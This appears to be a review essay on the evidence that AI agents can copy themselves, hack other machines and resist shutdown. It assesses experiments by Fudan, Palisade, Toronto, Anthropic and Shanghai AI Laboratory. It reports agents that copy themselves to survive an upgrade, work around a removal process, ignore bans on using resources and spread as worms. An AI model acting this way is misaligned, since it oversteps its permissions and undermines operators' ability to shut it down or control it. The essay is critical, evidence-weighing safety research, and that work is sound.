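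Simulated services make models look more capable than they are. An imitation cloud company has no fraud department, and a simulated person may hand over money more easily than a real one. The Institute describes its tasks as simplified versions of the real actions and thinks the models it tested would probably have failed in real conditions. Weak testing methods, however, make models look less capable than they are, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

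Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of the evidence in 19 studies. They judged that RepliBench measures the ability it is meant to measure, but advised caution about whether it covers the whole ability and whether its results apply outside the laboratory. They counted it as weak evidence against the claim that models up to mid-2025 could replicate. The only other replication study they reviewed, which tested more of the replication steps together, supported that claim, so they called the overall evidence "speculative".

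None of the 19 studies received the top rating for relevance to the real world. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous abilities can receive it, because a realistic enough test would itself be dangerous. This limits how much certainty anyone can demand before acting, since a realistic demonstration of replication would be the very event a government wants to prevent.

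Tests also become less useful once models pass nearly every task, because the scores can no longer show whether a new model is slightly or far better than the last. This has already happened in related areas. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a version of Claude Mythos completed all of the Institute's simulated cyberattacks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. To judge whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

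The published RepliBench scores had not reached that point by summer 2025, when even the best models failed more than a third of the time on some measures. The scores are good evidence of how fast the separate skills were improving. But they are now more than a year old and cover none of the models that made the large jumps in hacking ability in 2026, so they are poor evidence of what the latest models can do.

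## Tests of the whole replication sequence

An *end-to-end test* requires one AI system to complete the whole replication sequence, from reaching a new computer to starting a working copy on it. Most of the published evidence comes from four groups: Fudan University in Shanghai, Palisade Research in Berkeley, a team led from the University of Toronto, and Anthropic. Each group has seen models finish the sequence. In each group's main test, the researchers told the model to make copies, so those results show ability, not what systems do unasked. The groups also made different steps easy, and in some of their best-known results a model copied a different model instead of itself.

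### Copying to a machine the agent could already use

In December 2024, a team at Fudan reported that two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. Neither was among the strongest models of the time. In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues) extended the work to 32 models.

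All 32 were open-weight models, because an agent that rents its model from a company cannot make an independent copy. The agent had to log in to a service that gave it a new machine, move its own weights and scaffold there, install the supporting software, and start everything. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered a greeting. The team did not tell the agents how to do any of this, and it left some necessary programs off the list of required software, so the agents had to notice what was missing.

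But the team made access very easy. The login details were in the agent's instructions, and the "new machine" was a container on the same server, with a powerful AI chip ready. The agent had no security to defeat, no bill to pay and nobody trying to stop it. These experiments therefore tested whether an agent could identify its own components and rebuild itself in an empty container.

Eleven of the 32 systems replicated at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B, each succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5 14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Some of the other 21 systems may also have been able to replicate, since a system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials.

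Models that scored higher on a general test of ability had higher success rates. The correlation was 0.69, so general ability accounted for about half of the variation in success rates between systems. Larger models did not always do better, since Qwen2.5 32B did as well as Mistral Large, which has almost four times as many parameters.

The agents of 2023 had mostly failed because they could not recover from errors, and these agents were much better at it. They typically began with a vague plan and filled in the details as they explored the machine. In one successful run, an agent's first plan was just to start the model with "the correct script", and it identified that script two rounds later. Without being asked, some agents stopped other programs that were in their way. The team also gave agents harder targets, with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space, and some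 agents adapted and succeeded.

These results seemed to contradict reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that their models could do few of the tasks that replication requires. Pan and colleagues pointed out that even the best models they tested ranked well below those companies' models on many public leaderboards. They suspected that the companies' scaffolds had failed to bring out what the models could do, but they could not check this because the companies had not published enough detail.

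The companies had also set different tasks. One of OpenAI's involved creating a Bitcoin wallet, whereas a Fudan agent only had to use login details it already had. Both explanations are probably partly right. The Fudan results are good evidence that modest models could install a copy by early 2025, but they give no evidence of whether those models could have found somewhere to put it.

### Whether the Fudan systems crossed a red line

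In their December paper, the Fudan researchers claimed that AI systems had already passed the red line on self-replication. Whether that is true depends on whose definition of the red line they were using.

The Beijing statement of 2024 said that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In the experiments, a person approved the copying by ordering it, but the rule concerns what a system is able to do, and the same commands would have worked without approval. It is harder to judge whether the agents had assistance, because they did all the technical work but needed a login and a machine that people had supplied.

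Pan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI treated "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk. But under OpenAI's 2023 policy, a replicating model counted as a critical risk only if it also survived profitably in the outside world. None of the Fudan systems earned any money or left the server, so they did not meet this threshold.

One commentator on the December paper judged that the systems fell short of METR's threshold for ARA but had plausibly crossed the self-replication red line. The commentator suggested asking which kinds of red line exist and which systems can cross each. This seems more useful than arguing over a single line. A developer cannot apply a rule against copying "without assistance" until somebody decides whether a supplied password counts as assistance.

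### Breaking into the next machine first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, Palisade's researchers gave an agent no login to a target machine and told it to break in and install a complete AI system there, including the model's weights and the scaffold. In most runs the target was a second container on the same physical server, connected to the agent's container by an isolated network. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

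Only the open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not copy theirs, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5 122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Euronews (2026) described the research as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication and listed Claude and GPT models among those tested, which could easily mislead readers into thinking that Claude had copied itself.

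Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 left a working copy of Qwen in 29 of 36 runs (81%), and GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 36 (33%). Opus 4.6 refused four times and GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, so their success rates across all runs were 72% and 15%. Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but an attacker who can only rent a model also has to deal with its refusals.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in two of 36 runs (6%). Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Each model had 36 runs, so the true rates probably lie between 2% and 18% for Opus 4 and between 65% and 90% for Opus 4.6.

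The stages of each run show where the improvement came from:

| Model | Runs without refusal | Took full control of the target | Moved the weights there | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

The oldest Claude model already broke into the target every time. Over the nine months, Claude models got better at moving a file of about 119 gigabytes and getting a model running on an unfamiliar machine. The AI Security Institute had found in 2025 that models were weak at installing copies and keeping access to computers. Palisade's results suggest that installing copies is largely no longer a weakness, at least for the best models on suitable hardware.

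Qwen3.6 27B copied its own weights in 33% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.4. The two results are not fully comparable because the test conditions differed. The Qwen model could hand the installation to a second agent, which started with an empty working memory, while GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session. The Qwen model also had a smaller file to move. Even so, the Qwen model, which runs on a single rented chip costing $1 to $2 an hour, could break into a computer and copy itself there.

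### Copies that make copies

Palisade then tested whether the copies could copy themselves. The researchers told a successful copy of Qwen3.5 122B to attack another container, then repeated the process with one of the new copies. Success rates fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, again excluding refusals. If each copy makes a single attempt, the chance of an unbroken chain of three is only about 0.1%, the product of these rates. A real replicator could try many times, so its chances would be better.

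The team also ran one chain across rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6 27B a single instruction on the first computer. The model broke into the second and installed itself there, and its copies went on to the third and fourth. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened. The researchers had arranged for each copy to find its next target at a known address, so the run shows that a chain can work across real networks but does not show that the copies could have found targets on their own.

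In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of moving them from the first computer, though nobody had suggested this. A company therefore can't count on noticing a large file leaving its systems, because a replicator based on an open-weight model may not need to send one.

An Opus 4.6 agent that started a chain this way would leave behind copies of a weaker model, which succeeded 19% of the time in the same test. The Decoder describes a public simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but it assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In its paper, Palisade says the main obstacle is likely to be a shortage of suitable targets, because few computers on the internet have the right chips and even fewer are also easy to break into.

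### The "soft jelly" objection

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, objected that Palisade had tested its agents in environments "like soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable but expected much less alarming results in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

Palisade's researchers concede much of this. Each target had one simple security flaw and none of the usual protections, such as limits on repeated attempts or intruder detection. Each also stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. They reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that models' hacking skills are improving separately.

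This is a reasonable answer about the installation step. Earlier models were poor at installing copies and the newest models are good at it, and the targets' weak defences did little to make that step easier. But the 81% is still not a reliable estimate of what would happen on a defended network. Every Claude model broke in almost every time, so the test could not measure how much harder a better-protected target would have been. O'Reilly's point about monitoring also applies after the break-in, when a defender might notice a computer running an unfamiliar AI model.

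Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Others read the same results more cautiously. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the outside expert Antoine Casanova-Mazet said the "genuinely new" part was the trajectory, meaning the rise from 6% to 81%. The study seems most useful as evidence of that rise, because the targets stayed the same from one model to the next, so their weakness cannot explain the improvement.

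### A worm that runs on the machines it takes over

Unlike Palisade's agents, which had a known target, the worm built by Guan and colleagues had to explore an unfamiliar network and choose its own targets. The team, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices.

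This worm used an open-weight model to study each machine and work out an attack for it, whereas an ordinary worm follows fixed routes. When it took over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installed a copy of the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the agent, which sent its queries to a model on one of the stronger machines. The worm therefore needed no account with an AI company, so no company could have cut off its access to the model.

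The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average, and for seven in the longest chains. Once the worm controlled a machine, it nearly always managed to put a working agent there.

It also read published security notices during the attack and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. This is stronger evidence of adaptation than anything in the Fudan or Palisade tests, where the agents adapted mainly to errors in their own work. WannaCry used a flaw that had had a fix available for months. A worm that can turn a new notice into an attack within days would leave companies much less time to install fixes.

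However, the conditions favoured the worm. The researchers had planted common security flaws on every machine, so the 62% comes from a deliberately weak network. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. This reduced the risk of publishing the work, but it means the experiment did not test whether such a worm could spread unnoticed.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It also notes that familiar defences would still block the worm's routes: fixing flaws, cancelling stolen passwords, and separating parts of a network so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest.

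Guan and colleagues do not really dispute this. Two of the defences they propose are isolating networks more widely and adapting the worm itself to find and repair flaws. They argue that repairing any one flaw no longer stops the worm, because it can look for another. A well-maintained network would have few others, but many networks are not well maintained. The team calls the threat "a present capability". That fairly describes what skilled people can build, but the experiment did not measure how far the worm would get on an ordinary company network.

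It is unclear how much of the worm's success was due to the model itself. Small models tend to forget what they have found, repeat failed attempts and lack specialised knowledge. The Toronto researchers compensated with an elaborate scaffold that stored discoveries, split the work into stages and supplied technical information when the model needed it, whereas Palisade had used general-purpose scaffolds that anyone can download. The Toronto experiment is therefore good evidence that expert programmers could turn a small model into a worm, but weaker evidence that a small model could become one with only ordinary tools. Once somebody has built such a scaffold, however, copying it takes almost no effort, and each copy of the worm includes it.

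### Doing without powerful computers

If replicators needed data-centre chips, defenders could concentrate on a fairly small number of valuable machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic published on October 12, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether cheap household devices would be enough. The study combined several experiments, but no small model copied itself from start to finish in any of them.

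*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether such devices could run a capable model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across the boxes. It worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of such answers to finish a job.

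华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, makes clear that the researchers set up the boxes themselves. The experiment therefore tested hardware. No AI system divided itself among 15 devices, which would probably be much harder than installing itself on one.

A single cheap device can run only a much smaller model. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tested a Google model with one billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as each TV box. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One evening's test is only anecdotal evidence, but an agent that invents devices would make little progress in installing copies of itself.

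A mid-sized model did much better at installation. Zhou and Freeman tested whether Qwen3.5 9B could install and run another model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nine types of hardware, including a small circuit-board computer, a Mac and a PC with a gaming graphics card. It succeeded on eight. A programmer has to prepare a conventional worm for each kind of machine, but this model used the error messages to work out what to change.

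### Notes for the next copy

Qwen3.5 9B became better at setting up models when each attempt left the next a text file of notes on what the agent had tried and what had gone wrong. Without any retraining, these notes raised the success rate from 45% in the first of six generations to between 61% and 84% in later ones.

Passing notes to later copies is the simplest kind of adaptation open to a replicator, and the experiment is among the most direct evidence that it works. The researchers' software saved the notes and gave them to each new agent, which an agent on its own would have to do reliably without that help. The notes would help most when later copies met similar devices. That may be common among mass-produced TV boxes, where thousands of copies could reuse one copy's solution.

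Advice from a stronger model was apparently much less useful than a record of earlier failures. 华尔街见闻 reports that the researchers let Qwen3.5 9B consult Claude Opus 4.8 when it got stuck, but this did not help because the small model could not identify what to ask. If that result holds more widely, cutting small replicators off from advanced commercial models would weaken them less than one might expect.

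### GLM-5.2 on eight imitation devices

To test replication, Zhou and Freeman used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They placed a worm on one and told it to spread to the others, setting up a working model on each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No smaller open-weight model completed the sequence. They could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model with a 90% chance of completing each of ten independent steps has only about a 35% chance of completing all ten.

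GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and less capable model, on each device rather than copying itself. The replicator that Zhou and Freeman warn about would need a model that can do GLM-5.2's work and is small enough to fit on the devices, and this test did not demonstrate such a model.

The researchers had also left the devices open, so the worm needed no password. They said this made the results an upper bound and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as Saxton reports. Five trials are also too few to give a precise success rate.

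Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, was much harsher. He complained that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the devices were deliberately unprotected. According to Nolan, he wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and that even then it had not demonstrated what its headline claimed.

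His first two complaints apply to all four groups' main tests. They would be serious objections to a claim that AI systems will spread by themselves, but not to a claim about ability, since a criminal could launch a worm and tell it to spread, just as the researchers did.

The missing passwords are a stronger objection, though they would matter more in a test of company servers. 华尔街见闻 cites Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that included more than two million machines at its peak, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. Many devices of this kind are evidently easy to take over. Zhou and Freeman could also answer that other tests have already measured models' ability to break in, and that setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware was the step that needed more study. But a model that can do each step separately may still fail to do them in sequence, as the smaller models did in Zhou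 and Freeman's own test.

Kurtzer is right about the headline in one important respect. The study's title says that models *may* be able to replicate without a data centre, and the evidence for this possibility is mostly a projection.

### The projection for small models

Zhou and Freeman measured how quickly small open-weight models had improved. They calculated that, if the trend continued, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They thought small models that carry their own weights from device to device might become possible soon afterwards.

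Even if the projection is correct, matching GLM-5.2 would mean succeeding on eight unprotected imitation devices, which would not test the break-in. A model of 30 billion parameters would also be too big for one TV box. It would have to run across many boxes at a speed closer to the first experiment's 0.39 tokens a second, so jobs that take minutes in a data centre could take days.

Small models had already gone further on more powerful hardware. In May, Qwen3.6 27B, which is below the 30-billion-parameter limit, broke into three computers in a row and copied itself to each. The results probably differ mainly because of the targets. Palisade used servers with data-centre chips, on which AI developers run such models every day, while an imitation TV box is an unusual place to install one. Palisade also counted one new copy as a success, whereas Zhou and Freeman required eight working devices.

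*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) provides a later, partial check. Researchers asked 34 models to write a self-replicating program and required that a copy of its copy still work. Five leading commercial models succeeded, as did two open-weight ones, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models that the researchers ran on their own computers succeeded. The researchers took this as a sign that models small enough to fit on a personal machine cannot yet write a replicator, while leading models and the largest open-weight ones they tested can.

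That result is some evidence against the projection, but it is not decisive. The researchers had compressed the 18 local models to save memory, which can make a model less capable, and writing a replicating program is a different task from installing a model on an unfamiliar device. A small model might also be able to use a replicating program that a larger one had written. The Toronto worm was similar in that people had written its scaffold and the model only had to use it.

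### The four designs compared

None of the four groups required a system to earn money or rent a computer, although acquiring resources is the first part of the definition of ARA. Fudan's agents were given a machine, and the agents in the other experiments took over someone else's machines. The results are therefore evidence mainly about replicators that steal computing power, and they don't show whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its own computing.

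| | Fudan (2024–2025) | Palisade (May 2026) | Toronto (June 2026) | Anthropic (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system copied | Its own weights and scaffold | Qwen models: their own weights. Claude and GPT: Qwen's weights | The agent, plus an open-weight model on machines with a suitable processor | GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, not itself |
| Where the copies went | A container on the same server | Mostly a container on the same server; in one chain, separate computers in four countries | A network of 33 varied machines | Eight cloud computers imitating Android devices |
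| Help from researchers | Login details and a ready machine | The target's address; a second agent for Qwen models | A scaffold built for the task | A starting worm and open access to the devices |
| Missing defences | All, since the agent had permission to enter | Monitoring, intruder detection and limits on attempts | Repairs for common flaws, which the team had planted | Passwords |
| Trials | Ten for each of 32 systems in March 2025 | 36 each for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, excluding refusals | 15 runs of seven days | Five |
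| Main result | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once | Opus 4.6: 81%. GPT-5.4: 33%. Qwen3.6 27B: 33% | Copies on 62% of machines, on average | All eight devices in four trials, seven in the fifth |

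## Whether AI systems copy themselves without being told to

An agent that copies itself on command may never do so otherwise. In theory, an agent might replicate unasked because copies would help with almost any goal, but it might avoid adapting by retraining itself because it could lose the goals it started with. In experiments, many agents have copied themselves without being told to when extra copies helped with a job they had been given. There is no good evidence yet that any agent has done so just to keep existing.

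### Why copying would help with most goals

A system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces this idea to a 2008 paper by Omohundro. He used microeconomic reasoning to argue that an efficient system with almost any goal would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from change, gain resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to. For example, a system whose goal is to make paper clips will make more of them if it keeps running.

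Copies can do more work than one system, and it is more likely that at least one will survive. If each copy has a 50% chance of lasting the year, and losing one does not affect the others, the chance that at least one of ten copies survives is 99.9%.

Omohundro's argument supports adaptation less clearly than copying, because retraining might make a system more efficient but could also change its goal. The argument applies to systems that plan ahead toward goals that take time to reach, so it doesn't imply that every AI system will try to survive. An agent that answers one question and stops, for example, has little use for a copy. Copying can also make shutdown more likely, since an operator who notices unexplained copies may shut down all of them.

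### Why a system might refuse to change itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People usually worry about advanced AI because a very capable system could have any goals and would probably seek resources and power whatever they were, and because nobody knows how to give it the right ones. Salib points out that an AI system thinking of building a better one would face the same problems. He describes such systems as having fears and reasons, but only to explain how they would act.

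Suppose a system that makes paper clips builds a more capable successor and gives it the same goal. If the goal credits each system only with the paper clips it makes itself, the two are rivals for the same steel. They could instead share a single score, but training doesn't reliably make a system care about its score. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A paper-clip maker might similarly come to value bending metal while its successor came to value casting it, and the older system would then see the successor as wasting steel.

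This is mainly an argument against adaptation, especially retraining. It is weaker against replication, because an exact copy starts with the same goals. Salib thinks even exact copies might be rivals, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. But he notes that exact copies could predict one another's plans, which should make it easier for them to cooperate. Companies also mostly give their agents goals through instructions, such as keeping a website running, and a copy can follow them as well as the original can. A system persuaded by both Omohundro and Salib would therefore copy itself but avoid retraining.

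Salib's argument does not apply to a system that fails to see the danger, or to one that knows how to pass its goals on to a successor. He expects both kinds of system to be rare. He thinks recognising the danger is easier than improving an AI system, and controlling a successor's goals is harder than either, so a system able to improve itself should already see the danger but not yet know how to avoid it.

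*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, offers a little evidence on whether current agents protect themselves from change. It covers agents that read Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Each agent could edit its own file of standing instructions. Agents built on more capable models often rewrote this file on their own initiative, while those built on weaker models generally left it alone. Agents rewrote the file much less often when the original version put security first.

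The changes made the agents safer. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a file that one agent had rewritten, the success rate of 30 attempts to manipulate the model fell from 53% to 33%. They attribute this to the unusually large number of posts about security on the forum. But an agent whose instructions change with what it reads does little to protect its goals. Salib's argument may still hold for retraining, which changes a system much more deeply than editing a text file does.

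### Direct orders and refusals

When researchers order an agent to copy itself, they get evidence about its own inclination to do so only if it refuses. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that GPT-5.4 often refused and Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally did. These refusals are hard to interpret because the researchers also told the models to break into a computer, and the models may have refused only because of that.

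### Goals that make copying useful

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that an agent copied itself without being told to. They gave it a file about a planned system upgrade and asked it to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade. The agent reasoned that it would have to exist throughout the upgrade to do this, and copied itself to another device.

The team's website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, appears to describe the same case, but says the agent was doing "an irrelevant task" when it learned that people intended to shut it down. Calling the task irrelevant is misleading, because the task was to keep things running and copying was a reasonable way to do that. The case still supports the team's broader point that replication could result from a gap between what people ask for and what they mean. The team also reported an agent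 avoiding shutdown, but in that test the researchers had told it to replicate.

Xudong Pan, who led this work, told a journalist in 2026 that in further experiments, agents given a little prompting broke into remote computers and chose to copy themselves there to gain resources. However, one of the prompts he has used tells an agent to prevent itself from being killed. That prompt gives the agent the goal of surviving, so the result cannot show whether the agent would have had that goal without it.

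Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most systematic tests. It gave 21 models (a few counted twice, once with written reasoning and once without) two jobs whose instructions did not mention copying. The first edition of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, described one job in July 2025. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covered both, and Liu and colleagues discussed the second job again in 2026. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

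In the first job, the agent ran as an online service on a cluster, a group of computers that share work. It was receiving more requests than it could handle, and it was told to take "appropriate measures" until its load was healthy again. A healthy load required three copies of the agent in total.

In the second job, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept removing copies of it to free up computing power. Adding copies to the shrinking group helped only briefly, so to succeed, the agent had to set up a separate group that the process would not shrink.

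Each model attempted each job ten times. In the overload job, 18 of the 21 copied themselves at least once. The July report used the rate of copying as its main measure of risk, but this counts an agent as dangerous for solving the problem correctly. Zhang and colleagues prefer the *overuse rate*, the share of attempts in which an agent made more copies than the job needed. The results for seven of the models show how much this rate depended on the job:

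| Model | Overload job: made too many copies | Shutdown job: made too many copies | Shutdown job: set up a separate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |

Qwen2.5 72B's rate in the shutdown job was 0%, but Liu and colleagues describe a run in which it repeatedly asked for nine copies inside the shrinking group. The measure evidently leaves such copies out, so the 0% doesn't show that the model was cautious. The rates can also hide rare but extreme runs. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one of its ten attempts at the overload job, but it made 38 copies across all ten, so that attempt must have produced at least 11.

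Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication". The proportion is fair, since 11 of the 21 made too many copies in at least three of their ten attempts at the shutdown job. But "uncontrolled" is too strong, because the agents had permission to add copies, and the copies stayed on a cluster where the researchers could delete them. Models such as Claude and GPT-4o stayed on their developers' servers, so each new copy was only another small program that called the same model.

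### Bans and threats

Zhang and colleagues repeated the overload job with four models, this time forbidding the agent to use any of the cluster's resources, which it would need to do to add copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely, and o4-mini copied itself in two of ten attempts, down from nine. But Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning switched off, still copied itself in nine attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their figures for Claude Sonnet 4 contradict this.

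The researchers then kept the ban and threatened to shut down and replace any agent that failed. o4-mini now copied itself in three attempts instead of two, and made too many copies in two instead of none. Zhang and colleagues see this as a "concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake", but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Across the four models, agents copied themselves in 22 of 40 attempts with the threat and 21 of 40 without it, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that the threat mattered.

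The shutdown job seems to be stronger evidence, because the Claude models made too many copies most of the time, which they never did in the overload job. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a threat to a model's main objective can bring out aggressive strategies that it doesn't otherwise use. However, the two jobs differed in more than the threat. The overload job had a clear finishing point, a healthy load, while in the shutdown job the original group kept shrinking no matter what the agent did.

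Some agents seem to have lost track of whether they had finished. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate group, checked the original, saw that it was still shrinking, and set up another. In a different run, Qwen3-32B ordered the same new group twice without checking whether the first order had worked. Mistakes like these can produce many copies even if the agent has no wish to survive.

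Even so, the shutdown job shows agents working around a control. The agents were told that the cluster was short of resources and might remove copies as a result. A careful engineer would probably have asked before moving the service out of that process's reach. The agents had conflicting signals about what their operators wanted, and several put the assigned job first.

### Ordinary work and the incidents of 2026

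Evidence from tasks that do not require copying is more reassuring. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, even as models became much better at replication tasks. But those tests covered models up to 2025, which were less able to act on any tendency to replicate than current models are.

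Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three cases of unauthorised access, about one in 47,000. Such access can be a step towards replication, but an agent that breaks into a computer has not copied itself. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because many of the runs may have given the agent no opportunity to break in. Companies also now run so many agents that even very rare behaviour will occur fairly often.

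The break-in at Hugging Face was much larger, but METR's findings about it concern agents that OpenAI was already running, not agents that copied themselves. The findings still show that a large group of agents can go far beyond its instructions to get a better result.

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 comes closest to replication, because competing agents wrote self-replicating malware. But an agent can write such malware without replicating itself, since the malware need not contain the model that wrote it. Competition may also have made spreading useful, in which case the study resembles the Shanghai jobs more than ordinary work. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制，能在智能烤箱等物联网设备上运行* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it had found no fully out-of-control program that could replicate by itself.

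Jessica Ji, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, notes that researchers often have to contrive a situation before a model misbehaves. This criticism is fair for the prompts about being killed but less fair for the overload job, since companies add copies of busy services every day. Pan finds the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents important because they affected real commercial systems. He expects unwanted replication to become more likely as agents plan further ahead, remember more and recover better from failure.

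### A drive to persist or too much zeal

An agent that makes ten copies of itself when three would be enough might be trying to survive, or it might just be making sure it finishes its task. The published experiments cannot distinguish these explanations well, but a few changes to them would help.

Researchers could check whether an agent keeps its extra copies after the job is over. An agent that made them only to do the job would have no reason to keep them, while one with a drive to persist would try to. The Shanghai agents were supposed to give up copies when demand fell, but the published measures do not record whether they did. Researchers could also put the agent in charge of some other program, such as a database. If it makes just as many unnecessary copies of the database, its copying has little to do with preserving itself.

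The clearest test would be a job that the agent can finish only by shutting itself down. For example, researchers could ask it to hand a service over to a newer model and then switch itself off. An overzealous agent should do this promptly. If an agent repeatedly stalled, or secretly left a copy running, that would be much better evidence of a drive to persist.

Omohundro's argument makes the distinction less sharp, because an agent that cares only about its job still has a reason to survive until the job is done. Some jobs never end, as in Salib's example of an AI told to clean one room, which might keep rechecking for dust indefinitely and use up a large share of the world's resources. An agent told to keep a service available at all times could keep replacing lost copies for years, and to the people trying to remove it, this would look much like a drive to survive.

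The difference matters more to developers who hope to prevent replication through training. If the cause is zeal, they can reward agents for using fewer resources, stopping when a job is done, and asking before they work around a control. Training a model to refuse requests to replicate would not help much, because nobody makes such a request in these cases. Developers would also have to change what they reward, since the cheating that METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 suggests that training encourages agents to get results by any available means.

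A drive to persist would be harder to remove. By Omohundro's reasoning, a system with such a drive would also try to protect the drive from change. If it recognised a test, it might avoid copying itself until the test was over. Training it on more such tests could then teach it to recognise them, and its good results would be weak evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. A fixed limit on the number of copies an agent can start would work against both zeal and a drive to persist, but only on computers whose owners enforce the limit.

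## Whether copies could survive, multiply and be shut down

If an agent copies itself, for whatever reason, the copies become hard to stop only if they keep running and multiply faster than people remove them. Nobody has published a test of this outside a laboratory. But every copy needs a model and a computer to run it on, and most also need money. Those needs determine who could cut the copies off, and simple arithmetic gives some idea of how fast those people would have to act.

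### From release to large numbers

METR uses the term *rogue replication* for the danger that an AI system could acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and prevent people from shutting it down. To become a large problem, a system would have to escape its developer's control, earn an income, obtain computing power, avoid shutdown and make many copies of itself. The evidence is much stronger for some stages than for others.

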